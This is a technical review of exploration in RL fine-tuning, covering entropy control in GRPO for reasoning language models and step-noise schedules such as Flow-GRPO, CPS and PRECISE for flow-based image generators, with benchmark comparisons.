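When Jin and colleagues tested these methods, neither improved average accuracy, but both raised pass@64. They also tried ignoring a few positive-advantage tokens chosen at random rather than by covariance. Average accuracy was almost the same as with Clip-Cov, but pass@64 was 2.7 points lower, so choosing tokens by covariance may help preserve less common solutions.

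Clip-Cov can also fail completely. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the accuracy of one 7B model trained with it fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on the math benchmark MATH500 within 400 steps and never recovered. Answers grew until they hit the length limit, nearly every rollout failed, and most updates had no differences in reward to learn from.

Entropy bonuses and covariance methods partly overlap. Petrenko and colleagues lower the advantages of likely tokens and raise those of unlikely ones, adjusting the strength to keep entropy near its starting level. They prove that one version of this method is equivalent to an entropy bonus. Another version, which gives extra weight to rare tokens in correct answers and softens the penalty on rare tokens in wrong ones, scored higher than GRPO on mathematics and on AppWorld, a set of tasks carried out in simulated apps.

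### Reinforcing correct answers sampled hot

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, control entropy with a small number of extra rollouts sampled at a different temperature. They first tried changing the temperature of all rollouts when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, and entropy collapsed at every temperature they tried. (The *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* run at 0.85, where entropy rose, shows that this doesn't always happen.)

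They then kept the ordinary rollouts and added 64 samples per update that were either all correct or all incorrect.

| Extra samples | High temperature | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Entropy rises | Entropy falls faster |
| Incorrect | Entropy falls faster | Entropy rises, but reward collapses |

A simple case suggests why the pattern reverses. Reinforcing samples pulls the model toward the distribution they came from, and penalizing them pushes it away. Suppose two correct tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%. At a temperature of 1.2, the less likely token comes up 13.8% of the time, so reinforcement makes it more common. At 0.8, it comes up only 6% of the time, so reinforcement makes it rarer. Penalizing incorrect tokens has the opposite effects. When all rollouts use the same higher temperature, the effects of reinforcing correct rollouts and penalizing incorrect ones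 can largely cancel.

SCOPE-RL uses only correct extra samples and sets their temperature to

T = 1 + target entropy − current entropy

within the range 0.8 to 1.2. With a target of 0.5, a model whose entropy has fallen to 0.4 gets extra samples at 1.1, and one at 0.6 gets them at 0.9. The method aims for 64 correct extra samples alongside the usual 4,096 rollouts, or about 1.6%.

The update treats these samples as if the model had generated them at a temperature of 1. Correcting for the real temperature would normally make training more accurate, but when Wang and colleagues did this, entropy declined again, because the mismatch is what controls it.

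They compared the methods on seven mathematics benchmarks after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.56 |
| GRPO | 51.60 |
| Entropy bonus, weight 0.01 | 51.71 |
| Entropy bonus, weight 0.03 | 51.10 |
| Entropy bonus, weight 0.05 | 47.23 |
| DAPO, upper limit 1.3 | 51.87 |
| Upper limit 1.4 | 47.25 |
| Upper limit 1.5 | 46.66 |
| KL-Cov | 52.36 |
| CISPO, another clipping method | 53.21 |
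| SCOPE-RL | 54.84 |

The DAPO paper uses an upper limit of 1.28, slightly lower than the 1.3 in this comparison. The bonus weight of 0.01 did no harm here, though it made entropy explode for Cui and colleagues, so a weight that works in one setup may not work in another.

More than half of SCOPE-RL's 3.2-point gain over GRPO comes from the two small AIME sets. The gains were smaller on two other models. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.81 with SCOPE-RL and 47.71 with GRPO, and Qwen3-4B averaged 69.73 with SCOPE-RL and 67.77 with GRPO. Each of these comparisons used one training run per method. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three times with each method, using the same total number of rollouts. Averaged over the three runs, SCOPE-RL scored higher than GRPO on all 12 benchmarks, though on some the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

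With many attempts per problem, SCOPE-RL avoided the loss of coverage seen with GRPO. The table shows pass@1024 for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| SCOPE-RL | 86.7% | 76.7% |

SCOPE-RL's lead over the original model is two problems on AIME 2024 and one on AIME 2025. At pass@512, it scored slightly lower than the original on AIME 2024 (70.0% versus 71.7%). The improvement over GRPO is therefore clearer than any gain over the original model. Lucky guesses can also affect scores at such large k.

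The mathematical explanation covers only part of what the experiments found. Wang and colleagues prove that if reinforcing correct samples is lowering entropy, a slightly higher temperature makes entropy fall more slowly or even rise. The proof assumes a single decision, a policy that is a table with a separate logit for each choice, rewards of 0 or 1, independent gradients and very small updates. It applies only near a temperature of 1 and doesn't cover cases where entropy is already rising. It doesn't show whether the method keeps a full language model stable or what effects incorrect samples have. The method needs enough correct answers to reinforce, and the paper recommends starting with problems that the model gets right at least about 30% of the time.

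### Is higher entropy the cause of better learning?

If entropy itself improved learning, methods that preserve more of it should generally do better. Jin and colleagues compared many methods on the same model and data. The table gives single-attempt accuracy (averaged over 64 samples) and pass@64, both averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
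| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Entropy-based advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |
| Less weight on positive advantages | 0.19 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Bonus below a target entropy | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% |

Average accuracy had little relation to entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* adds an entropy term to each token's advantage to encourage exploration. Here, this entropy-based advantage left the model with even less entropy than GRPO did, yet its accuracy was among the highest. Every method that kept more entropy than GRPO had a higher pass@64, but Clip-Higher kept more than twice as much entropy as Clip-Cov and solved fewer problems.

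Higher entropy also hurt performance on programming problems, which weren't part of the training. GRPO solved 12.4% of them on a single attempt, compared with 5.9% for Clip-Higher. With 64 attempts, the two were much closer, at 34.6% and 32.4%. The GRPO model, which had less entropy, was mainly more reliable on problems that both could sometimes solve.

Later results are also evidence against treating entropy as a goal in itself. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a method that drove entropy close to zero early still reached 71.0% on MATH500 with a 7B model, although DAPO reached 77.2%. *What Broke & Why* describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up but accuracy fluctuated. In other runs, low entropy came with useful improvement. The paper recommends reading entropy alongside test accuracy.

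The best evidence that preserving entropy improves learning comes from later in training. Petrenko and colleagues found that models with more entropy over the whole run tended to score higher, while a difference only in the last few steps hardly mattered. They also trained models on mathematics or AppWorld, then switched them to the other task. Models first trained with GRPO learned the second task less well than those whose training had preserved entropy, and this held in both orders over three runs. However, the methods changed more than entropy, so the models may also have differed in other ways.

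The accuracy gains in *Internalize the Temperature* come closer to a direct test, because that method restored randomness to models that had already collapsed.

The amount of entropy also matters. With SCOPE-RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an entropy target of 0.5 gave the best average score, 54.84, compared with 53.00 at 0.25, 53.45 at 0.75 and 53.13 at 1.0. All four targets beat GRPO, but each score comes from a single run and the differences between them are small.

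These results suggest that very low entropy can hold back later learning and reduce the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. Raising entropy doesn't reliably improve learning, because the result depends on which tokens become more random. In the SCOPE-RL comparisons, a strong entropy bonus lowered GRPO's score by more than 4 points, while reinforcing correct answers sampled at high temperature raised it by more than 3.

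### Different words or different methods

Entropy measures variety in tokens, and different tokens can express the same idea. Suppose one model always solves a pair of equations by substitution but chooses between "so" and "therefore" at ten places, with equal probability. Those choices give its answers an entropy of 6.9 nats. A second model chooses with equal probability between substitution and elimination, and always writes the same solution for each method. Its entropy is 0.69 nats, a tenth of the first model's, even though it uses two methods.

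An entropy bonus can also reward nonsense. If a model puts 99% of its probability on a sensible token and spreads 1% over 1,000 useless ones, its entropy is about 0.125. A choice between two sensible tokens with probabilities of 97.3% and 2.7% has about the same entropy, so it earns about the same bonus.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses semantic entropy, a separate measure of how much answers vary in meaning. It orders the training problems from low to high semantic entropy and applies its strongest KL penalty to tokens with both low token entropy and high covariance.

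Wang and colleagues checked whether the extra entropy from SCOPE-RL was useful by tracking how often all eight rollouts for a prompt failed. Over four passes through the data, this share fell only from 41.1% to 39.8% under GRPO. Under SCOPE-RL it fell from 42.3% to 31.8%, so the model was finding correct answers to more problems. This is better evidence of useful exploration than entropy alone, though it doesn't show whether the answers used different methods.

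Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LaDi-RL* that sampling token by token is an inefficient way to find new approaches because it mostly produces rewordings. Their system first uses a diffusion model to generate a block of numbers that represents a line of reasoning, then writes several answers from each block. Adding noise to the block can change the whole approach. The system scores each approach by the average reward of its answers, so a good approach can still score well if one answer is badly written.

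Compared with token-level training, single-attempt accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher in programming and 5.7 points higher in mathematics. Pass@k was higher than the base model's. The system also has a different architecture and needs supervised training on written solutions first, so the gains can't be attributed to the change in exploration alone.

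## How is noise added to image generators, and how much is enough?

A language model already picks each token at random, so its developers only have to decide how random the picks should be. A flow model normally makes no random choices after it draws its starting noise, so developers have to add randomness to its steps before they can train it with GRPO. Too much randomness spoils the images that the reward model judges.

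### Why deterministic steps don't suit GRPO

A flow model labels each partly denoised image with a time t, which runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a finished image. At time t the image x is a blend:

x = (1 − t) × clean image + t × noise

The time t is therefore also the amount of noise left, measured as a standard deviation. From x, the network predicts the velocity v, which is the noise minus the clean image. Under ODE sampling, a step of size h is

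new x = x − h × v

Liu and colleagues argued in the Flow-GRPO paper that a flow model's deterministic steps provide too little exploration and make step probabilities computationally demanding. The computation is demanding because it requires estimating how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around each image.

*CrystalGRPO* (2026), which applies GRPO to models that predict crystal structures, notes that GRPO's ratio of new to old probability becomes useless when a step has only one possible result, because even a tiny change in the velocity makes the old result impossible.

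Adding Gaussian noise to each step solves these problems. If the noise has standard deviation s, the log-probability of a result is a constant minus its squared distance from the step's average result, divided by 2s². Suppose s is 0.22 and one value in the image landed 0.22 above average. An update that moves the average up by 0.022 makes that result about 10% more likely.

### Adding noise without changing the distribution

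Adding noise alone would make the image too noisy for its time t, so the program has to compensate. For example, if a single value has a variance of 1 across many images, adding noise with a variance of 0.02 raises its variance to 1.02. If the program first shrinks every value by 1%, the variance drops to 0.9801, and the noise brings it back to 1.0001. The remaining error disappears as the steps get shorter.

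Flow-GRPO applies the same idea to whole images. Let p be the probability density of images at time t, and let each step add noise with standard deviation σ√h. Over a short step, the noise spreads the density out, changing it by

h × (σ²/2) × ∇²p

Moving each image by h × u, where u can depend on the image, changes the density by

−h × ∇·(p × u)

These two changes cancel if u = (σ²/2) × ∇ log p, because p × ∇ log p equals ∇p. The correction therefore moves each image toward more probable ones, and its factor of σ²/2 is half the rate at which the noise adds variance.

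The quantity ∇ log p is called the score, and a flow model can compute it from the velocity it already predicts. For a known clean image, x is Gaussian with mean (1 − t) × clean image and standard deviation t, so the score is −noise/t. The clean image is unknown during generation, so the program uses the network's best guess of the noise, which is x + (1 − t) × v. The complete SDE update is

new x = x − h × v − h × σ²/(2t) × predicted noise + σ√h × fresh noise

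The first two terms are the ODE step. The third removes some extra predicted noise, and the fourth adds fresh noise in its place.

Raising a language model's temperature makes rare tokens more common, but an exact SDE produces each image as often as the ODE does. If every image in a group starts from its own noise, the group is also as likely to contain a rare kind of image as it would be with the ODE. In theory, then, step noise gives GRPO random actions to reinforce without widening the range of images.

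### Two noise scales

Flow-GRPO sets the noise scale to

σ = a√(t/(1 − t))

where the developer chooses a, normally 0.7. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, use the same SDE with a constant σ, normally 0.3.

| Time t | Flow-GRPO, a = 0.7 | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.3 |

The values 0.7 and 0.3 are therefore not comparable. Flow-GRPO adds far more noise early on, and DanceGRPO adds more once t falls below about 0.16. Flow-GRPO's formula is also infinite at t = 1, so the first step needs a modified formula.

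*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) puts such samplers on a single scale, where 0 is the ODE and 1 is the exact reverse of the process that turns images into noise. For a straight-line flow model, exact reversal corresponds to a = √2 (about 1.41), which is twice Flow-GRPO's default.

Changing a also changes the strength of any KL penalty. For a single step, the penalty is the squared distance between the average results of the current and reference models, divided by 2σ²h, so the same distance produces a larger penalty when there is less noise. At t = 0.5, the penalty for a given difference in velocity is about 32 times as large with a = 0.1 as with a = 0.7. A developer who lowers a without reducing the penalty's weight therefore also holds the model closer to the reference.

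### What happened when researchers varied the noise

Liu and colleagues varied the noise level *a* while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), an open image generator, to write text in pictures. Each prompt asked for a sign with certain words. To compute the reward, they divided the number of character edits needed to correct the sign by the number of characters requested, then subtracted the result from 1, with a minimum reward of zero. A sign reading "HELO" instead of "HELLO" would earn 0.8.

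With the noise level a at 0.1, the reward rose slowly. Learning sped up as the noise level increased to 0.7, but raising it to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Higher values damaged the images so badly that the reward fell to zero and training failed. The reward spread was zero because unreadable signs all earn the same reward.

The paper attributes the slow learning at 0.1 to limited exploration. But the images in a group already differ because of their starting noise, so a lack of variety probably isn't the whole explanation. GRPO reinforces the random part of each step. When that part is tiny, most of the difference in reward between two images comes from their starting noise, which training can't change. The update then mostly reinforces step noise that had little effect on the reward.

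Xue and colleagues varied their constant σ when training FLUX, another flow model. Values below 0.3 led to clearly lower rewards, while values above 0.3 sometimes made the trained model produce noisy images. They tested with ODE sampling, which adds no noise to the steps, so the model must have learned to make noisy images. Less noise may have been especially harmful here because DanceGRPO gives all images in a group the same starting noise, so only the noise added at each step makes them differ.

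In both experiments, a moderate amount of noise worked best, but neither shows how much would be right for another model, reward or number of steps. The number of steps matters because the SDE is exact only when steps are very short. Liu and colleagues saw no difference in quality between SDE and ODE images with 40 steps, but with 10 steps the SDE images had shifted colors and blurred details.

Flow-GRPO used 10 denoising steps per image in training and 40 only in testing. Training was more than four times as fast as with 40 steps, and the final reward was no lower. Cutting to 5 steps brought no consistent further gain. The paper's explanation is that GRPO uses only the relative quality of images in a group, which can be judged even when the images are poor. With this setup, SD3.5-M's score on GenEval, a test of whether images show the requested objects, counts, colors and positions, rose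 from 63% to 95%.

### Why large steps leave too much noise

Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, worked out where the defects come from. After a step from t to t − h, the image should contain noise with a standard deviation of t − h. The SDE update leaves two independent kinds of noise in the image, the remaining predicted noise and the fresh noise. Independent noises combine through their squares, so the total is

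noise left = √((t − h − σ²h/(2t))² + σ²h)

The total noise after a step is larger than t − h whenever σ is above zero. At t = 0.5 with a = 0.7, σ is 0.7. For a step of h = 0.1, the update reduces the old noise to 0.351 and adds fresh noise of 0.221, for a combined standard deviation of 0.415 instead of 0.40.

| Step size | Noise allowed | Noise left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.476 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.415 |
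| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

A step of 0.025, as in a 40-step run with equal steps, leaves almost exactly the right amount of noise. A step of 0.25 leaves nearly 50% too much. The network then receives a noisier image than t indicates, so it predicts the wrong velocity. Some noise also remains in the finished picture, where there should be none. By the same formula, a final step of 0.1 leaves noise of about 0.08 with Flow-GRPO's default and 0.105 with DanceGRPO's.

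Wang and Yu argue that this misleads the reward model, which may rank noisy images wrongly. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) similarly objects that reward models usually learn from clean images. Flow-GRPO's success with 10 steps is consistent with these objections, because a noisy ranking can still be right often enough to train on, even if a cleaner one may train the model faster.

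### Coefficients-Preserving Sampling

Wang and Yu's method, Coefficients-Preserving Sampling (CPS), replaces some of the predicted noise with fresh noise while keeping the total at the scheduled level. Its update is

new x = (1 − t + h) × predicted clean image + (t − h) × [cos(ηπ/2) × predicted noise + sin(ηπ/2) × fresh noise]

where the predicted clean image is x − t × v, and η is a number between 0 and 1. Because the squares of the cosine and sine add up to 1, the total noise is always t − h. Setting η to 0 gives the ODE step, and setting it to 1 replaces all the predicted noise.

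Wang and Yu compared CPS with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. PickScore and HPSv2 are reward models trained on people's preferences between images.

| Model and reward | Before training | Earlier method | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 22.06 | 23.90 (Flow-GRPO) | 24.25 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, PickScore | 21.86 | 23.39 (Flow-GRPO) | 23.78 |
| FLUX.1, HPSv2 | 0.304 | 0.364 (DanceGRPO) | 0.377 |
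| SD3.5-M, text rendering | 0.579 | 0.966 (Flow-GRPO) | 0.975 |
| SD3.5-M, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.97 (Flow-GRPO) | 0.97 |

On FLUX.1-dev, which used 6 steps in training and 28 in testing, CPS improved PickScore by 2.19 points and Flow-GRPO by 1.84. The two methods tied on GenEval at close to the maximum score, but CPS reached it faster. This fits Wang and Yu's explanation, since grain should affect a judgment of beauty more than a count of objects.

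However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing excess noise. CPS also explores more at t = 0.5 with a step of 0.1, where it adds fresh noise of 0.356 with η = 0.7, compared with 0.221 for Flow-GRPO with a = 0.7. Wang and Yu also dropped the division by the noise variance from the log-probability, because CPS failed to converge with it. When they made the same change to Flow-GRPO, it learned faster at first but ended at about the same level.

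Both methods did best at a noise setting of 0.7 in their text-rendering tests, and neither learned properly at 0.1. The agreement on 0.7 is partly a coincidence, because the number means something different in each method.

### PRECISE: matching the noise to the step size

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PRECISE* that CPS fixes the noise level but distorts the distribution of images. The predicted clean image is an average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If a noisy image could equally well become a black dog or a white dog, the average is a gray dog. An ODE step doesn't cause this distortion, because the predicted noise contains the information that the average leaves out. CPS loses some of that information when it replaces most of the predicted noise.

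They demonstrated this with points that should fall equally often on two rings, one inside the other. CPS put too many points on the inner ring, even with 1,280 steps. Shorter steps don't help because CPS replaces the same share of the noise at every step, however short (about 89% of its standard deviation when η is 0.7). Wang and Yu also describe a variant whose noise shrinks with the step size and which approaches Flow-GRPO's SDE for very short steps. The criticism therefore applies to the version they trained with, but not to every form of CPS.

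Zou and colleagues first ask how σ should vary with t. They measure denoising progress by the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, ((1 − t)/t)². Over a short step, the velocity raises this logarithm by 2h/(t(1 − t)). The SDE's correction raises it by a further σ²h/t², and the fresh noise lowers it by the same amount. More noise therefore makes the model do extra denoising that the fresh noise then undoes, and errors in the model's predictions matter more. The extra work, as a fraction of the ordinary work, is

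σ²(1 − t)/(2t)

To keep this fraction constant, σ must be proportional to √(t/(1 − t)), which is the form Flow-GRPO already used. The fraction is then a²/2, or about 25% at a = 0.7. With DanceGRPO's constant σ of 0.3, the fraction is 0.5% at t = 0.9 but 40% at t = 0.1, and it keeps rising toward the end of sampling. By this measure, DanceGRPO explores too little while the layout is forming and disturbs the image too much while the details are forming.

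PRECISE uses a = 1.5, about twice Flow-GRPO's value on the same scale. To take larger steps accurately, it assumes that the predicted clean image stays fixed during a step and solves the SDE exactly under that assumption. For a step from t to t′, the result is

new x = (1 − t′) × predicted clean image + t′ × [ρ × predicted noise + √(1 − ρ²) × fresh noise]

ρ = (t′(1 − t) / (t(1 − t′)))^(a²/2)

This method has the same form as CPS, but ρ depends on the step size. From t = 0.5, fresh noise makes up 77% of the noise level after a step of 0.1 and 45% after a step of 0.025. As steps get shorter, the method approaches the correct SDE. With 10 steps, it still loses some variety through averaging, because Zou and colleagues' argument against CPS applies to any single step of this form.

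The PRECISE paper checked its approximation on SD3.5-M against a simulation that divided each step into 400 smaller ones. The average error of a single step was 0.048 for PRECISE and 0.485 for the ordinary SDE update. Both used a noise level of a = 1.5, and the ordinary update would have had a smaller error at Flow-GRPO's usual 0.7. PRECISE was least accurate near the end of denoising.

The main experiment trained SD3.5-M on three rewards at once: PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Runs with 10 denoising steps lasted 3,000 iterations, and runs with 30 steps lasted 1,000.

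| Method | PickScore, 10 steps | PickScore, 30 steps | CLIPScore, 10 steps | CLIPScore, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 22.43 | 22.24 | 0.942 | 0.868 |
| Flow-GRPO | 23.24 | 23.23 | 1.018 | 0.967 |
| CPS | 23.67 | 23.29 | 1.026 | 0.994 |
| PRECISE | 23.75 | 23.42 | 1.038 | 1.002 |

PRECISE matched the best earlier scores in 13% to 53% fewer iterations, depending on the reward and the number of steps. Its final lead over CPS is small, and Zou and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the lead may be due to chance. With 10 steps, Flow-GRPO scored slightly higher than PRECISE on ImageReward, which was not used in training. On a newer model, FLUX.2 Klein, PRECISE reached a PickScore of 22.79, Flow-GRPO 22.59 and CPS 22.49, so CPS did not keep its advantage over Flow-GRPO.

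Zou and colleagues also changed DanceGRPO into PRECISE in two stages. The more accurate step raised PickScore by 0.83, and the new noise schedule raised it by another 0.49. Each stage also increased the noise setting, from 0.3 to 0.7 and then to 1.5, so the gains reflect the amount of noise as well as the method. Xue and colleagues had found no significant difference in quality when they tried other noise schedules, but they used the ordinary SDE update.

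The most useful result for choosing a noise level is from a test of PRECISE with 10 steps and PickScore as the reward, where performance was similar at a = 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and worse at 0.5 and 2.5. In Flow-GRPO's text-rendering test, raising the noise level from 0.7 to 1.0 brought no benefit, and values somewhere above that ruined training. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but much of the damage from high noise in Flow-GRPO probably came from inaccurate steps rather than from exploration itself. Zou and colleagues' test of different step counts supports this, because Flow-GRPO's results got much worse with only 6 steps, where its excess noise is greatest.

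### Learning more from a little noise

Another way to reduce the damage is to use less noise and learn more from it. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates two images from the same starting noise and adds a little fresh noise along the way, so the images share a layout but differ in details. It then subtracts one finished image from the other and trains the velocity at every step to move toward the better one, giving the pair more weight when the rewards differ more.

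Flow-GRPO reinforces the random noise that each step added. McAllister and colleagues object that most of this noise had nothing to do with the reward, and that nearly half of the individual changes to the velocity may make the image worse. The difference between two finished images points from the lower-reward image to the higher-reward one. Changing an early step in that direction isn't guaranteed to improve the final image, but McAllister and colleagues argue that it usually does in image generators.

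Their sampler also avoids the excess noise. Each step goes slightly past its target noise level to a cleaner image, then adds enough fresh noise to return to that level. By default, it replaces noise equal to about 7% of the noise level at each of 40 steps, while Flow-GRPO with a = 0.7 would replace about 23% halfway through a run of the same length. In the paper's experiments, the method learned faster than Flow-GRPO and reached higher rewards, so a small amount of step noise can be enough with an update different from Flow-GRPO's.

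*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey by Liu and colleagues, describes another alternative called GLASS Flows. Independent Gaussian noise can disrupt structure that the model has learned, so GLASS Flows uses a second flow to generate the random steps instead.

### Can a model explore without random steps?

Some methods add no noise to the steps. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need step probabilities, so it can generate training images with any sampler, including an ODE sampler. For each prompt, it generates a group of images, scores them and converts each reward to a number r between 0 and 1. An average image gets 0.5, better ones get more, and worse ones get less.

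The program then adds noise to the finished images, as in a flow model's original training, and asks the network for the velocity v. The target velocity is the added noise minus the clean image. The loss is

r × ‖v₊ − target‖² + (1 − r) × ‖v₋ − target‖²

v₊ = (1 − β) × old velocity + β × v

v₋ = (1 + β) × old velocity − β × v

The old velocity comes from the model that generated the images, and β controls how far the new model moves from it. With β = 1, v₊ is simply v, and v₋ is its mirror image on the other side of the old velocity. Suppose the old velocity is 1.0 and the target is 1.4. A very good image, with r = 1, pulls v toward 1.4. A very bad one, with r = 0, pulls the mirror image toward 1.4 and so pushes v toward 0.6. An average image leaves v at 1.0. Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues used only the good images.

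On GenEval, DiffusionNFT raised SD3.5-M's score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, whereas Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score was low because Zheng and colleagues turned off classifier-free guidance, a technique that compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt to make images follow it more closely. Across four tasks, they found DiffusionNFT 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO.

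DiffusionNFT adds noise during training after the images have been scored, so this noise isn't exploration noise and can't lead to an image the model hasn't already made. *Flow-Factory* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for these methods, lists the step noise for DiffusionNFT as zero. With ODE sampling, images for the same prompt then differ only because of their starting noise (*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, 2026).

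The starting noise alone can provide plenty of variety, because a new draw can change the whole composition. This also fits the theory of the SDE, which is supposed to produce the same distribution of images as the ODE. DiffusionNFT's results are therefore evidence against Flow-GRPO's claim that randomness from the starting noise alone explores too little. GRPO needs random steps largely because of how it computes its updates, and a method that computes them differently can work without random steps.

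DiffusionNFT's advantage was less clear in Zou and colleagues' experiments. After three days of training, its PickScore was 23.35, compared with 23.42 for PRECISE with 30 steps, while its CLIPScore was slightly higher, at 1.010. DiffusionNFT used its usual 25 steps in training. With 10, it became unstable and diverged after two days. The methods also differ in their loss and in how they generate images, so these comparisons don't show the effect of step noise alone.

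Without step noise, a developer has no noise setting like *a* to adjust. Generating more images per prompt gives more chances to find a rare one, but if nearly all starting noise leads to the same kind of picture, nearly all the images will still be of that kind. An accurate SDE has the same limitation, because its corrections keep the distribution of images unchanged.

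## Does it matter where in the generation the noise goes?

The timing of step noise affects which features differ among the images in a group, while the amount affects how much the images differ. A flow model settles the layout of a picture in its early denoising steps and the detail in its late ones. Suppose the images in a group share their starting noise. If the program adds fresh noise only in the early steps, the images have different layouts, and training can favor one layout over another. If it adds the noise only in the late steps, the layouts match, and training can only favor some textures and small details over others.

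*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* explains this order by comparing images with noise. Broad patterns, such as a bright sky over dark ground, are much stronger in natural images than fine ones, such as individual hairs. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale. For a pattern that repeats k times across the image, the signal-to-noise ratio at time t is proportional to

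((1 − t)/t)² / k^α

where α is a positive constant. Suppose α is 2 and a broad pattern becomes as strong as the noise at t = 0.5. A pattern ten times finer doesn't reach that point until t = 0.09, close to the end. Annealed decoding uses a similar idea in language models, where it makes the first tokens of an answer the most random.

### What a single final reward can't show

GRPO gives every step the same advantage, so when every step adds noise, it can't tell which of the random draws helped.

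In a simple model where N noisy steps contribute equally and independently to differences in reward, each step's contribution has a correlation of 1/√N with the final reward. With 25 noisy steps, the correlation is 0.2, and if the contributions are Gaussian, the noise at any given step helped in only 56% of the images that score above average. With four noisy steps, the correlation is 0.5 and the figure is 67%. Training still works with more noisy steps because the errors average out over many images, but it needs more images to learn the same thing.

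Differences in starting noise add to the problem, so several of the methods below start every image in a group from the same noise.

### Adding noise in only a few steps

*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of noisy steps. It uses SDE sampling in a window of four consecutive steps and ODE sampling in the other 21, and trains the model only on the four noisy steps. The window starts at the beginning of denoising and moves forward one step every 25 training iterations, so training focuses on layout first and detail later.

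The comparison is with DanceGRPO, which adds noise at all 25 steps and normally trains on 14 of them, chosen at random. ImageReward, like HPS-v2.1, is a model of human preference. The MixGRPO rows use the ordinary SDE update.

| Method, trained on FLUX | Steps used in the update | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 0.313 | 1.088 |
| DanceGRPO | 14 at random | 0.356 | 1.436 |
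| DanceGRPO | 4 at random | 0.334 | 1.335 |
| DanceGRPO | First 4 | 0.333 | 1.235 |
| MixGRPO, fixed window | First 4 | 0.354 | 1.580 |
| MixGRPO, random window | 4 in a row | 0.365 | 1.513 |
| MixGRPO, moving window | 4 in a row | 0.367 | 1.629 |

The two rows that train on the first four steps are the most informative. Both methods update the model on the same steps, but DanceGRPO also adds noise during the other 21, which affects the reward. Without that extra noise, ImageReward is 1.580 rather than 1.235. The two figures come from separate experiments in the paper, so other settings may differ too, but the gap is large and fits the simple model above.

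Moving the window matters less. A moving window beat the fixed one on both measures, but a version that moved at a steadily increasing pace scored 1.566 on ImageReward, slightly below the fixed window. Adding noise only in the first few steps seems to give most of the benefit.

Training on four steps instead of 14 also cut the time per iteration from 291 seconds to about 150. A faster version takes fewer, larger ODE steps after the window, when no more noise will be added. With a fixed window, it took 83 seconds per iteration and reached an ImageReward of 1.624. Taking larger steps before the window damaged the images badly.

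These experiments used several preference models at once as training rewards, so high scores from those models are partly expected. When HPS-v2.1 was the only training reward, MixGRPO still scored 1.396 on ImageReward, compared with 1.141 for DanceGRPO. MixGRPO's advantage was smaller on SD3.5-M. It had the highest HPS-v2.1 score of the methods tested, 0.342, but its ImageReward score of 1.485 was just below the 1.494 of DiffusionNFT, which needs no step noise.

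### Giving each step its own credit

Another response is to keep the noise at every step and measure what each step contributed. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, the method in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, predicts the finished image after each step, using five ODE steps, and scores the prediction. A step's gain is the change in score from the previous prediction. If four successive predictions score 0.70, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.90, the three steps between them have gains of 0.15, −0.05 and 0.10. Flow-GRPO would give all three steps the same credit for the final 0.90, including the second, which lowered the score.

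The gains add up to the total improvement, here 0.20, so raising them raises the final reward for a given starting noise. In a test on 256 prompts, the early steps had the largest gains. The program converts gains to advantages by comparing them across all steps and images in the group. Comparing each step only with the same step in other images slowed learning, because it gave tiny late changes as much weight as large early ones.

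A weakness of this approach is that a step can lower the predicted score while making a later improvement possible. The researchers tried sharing later gains with earlier steps, but crediting each step with only its own gain worked better. The predictions were also too unreliable to score with three or fewer extra steps.

The method learned faster than Flow-GRPO in all four of the paper's training setups and finished with a higher reward in three. After training on PickScore, it scored 0.71 on GenEval, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. Without classifier-free guidance, both scored 0.60. The paper also describes two simpler approaches to the same problem. TempFlow-GRPO weights the steps by a hand-set schedule, and Granular-GRPO trains only on the first half of the steps.

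Branching offers a more direct comparison. If two images are identical up to some step and then receive different noise, any difference in their rewards must come from that step or later ones. Averaging the rewards of several images from each branch would partly cancel the later noise and show which draw at the split was better.

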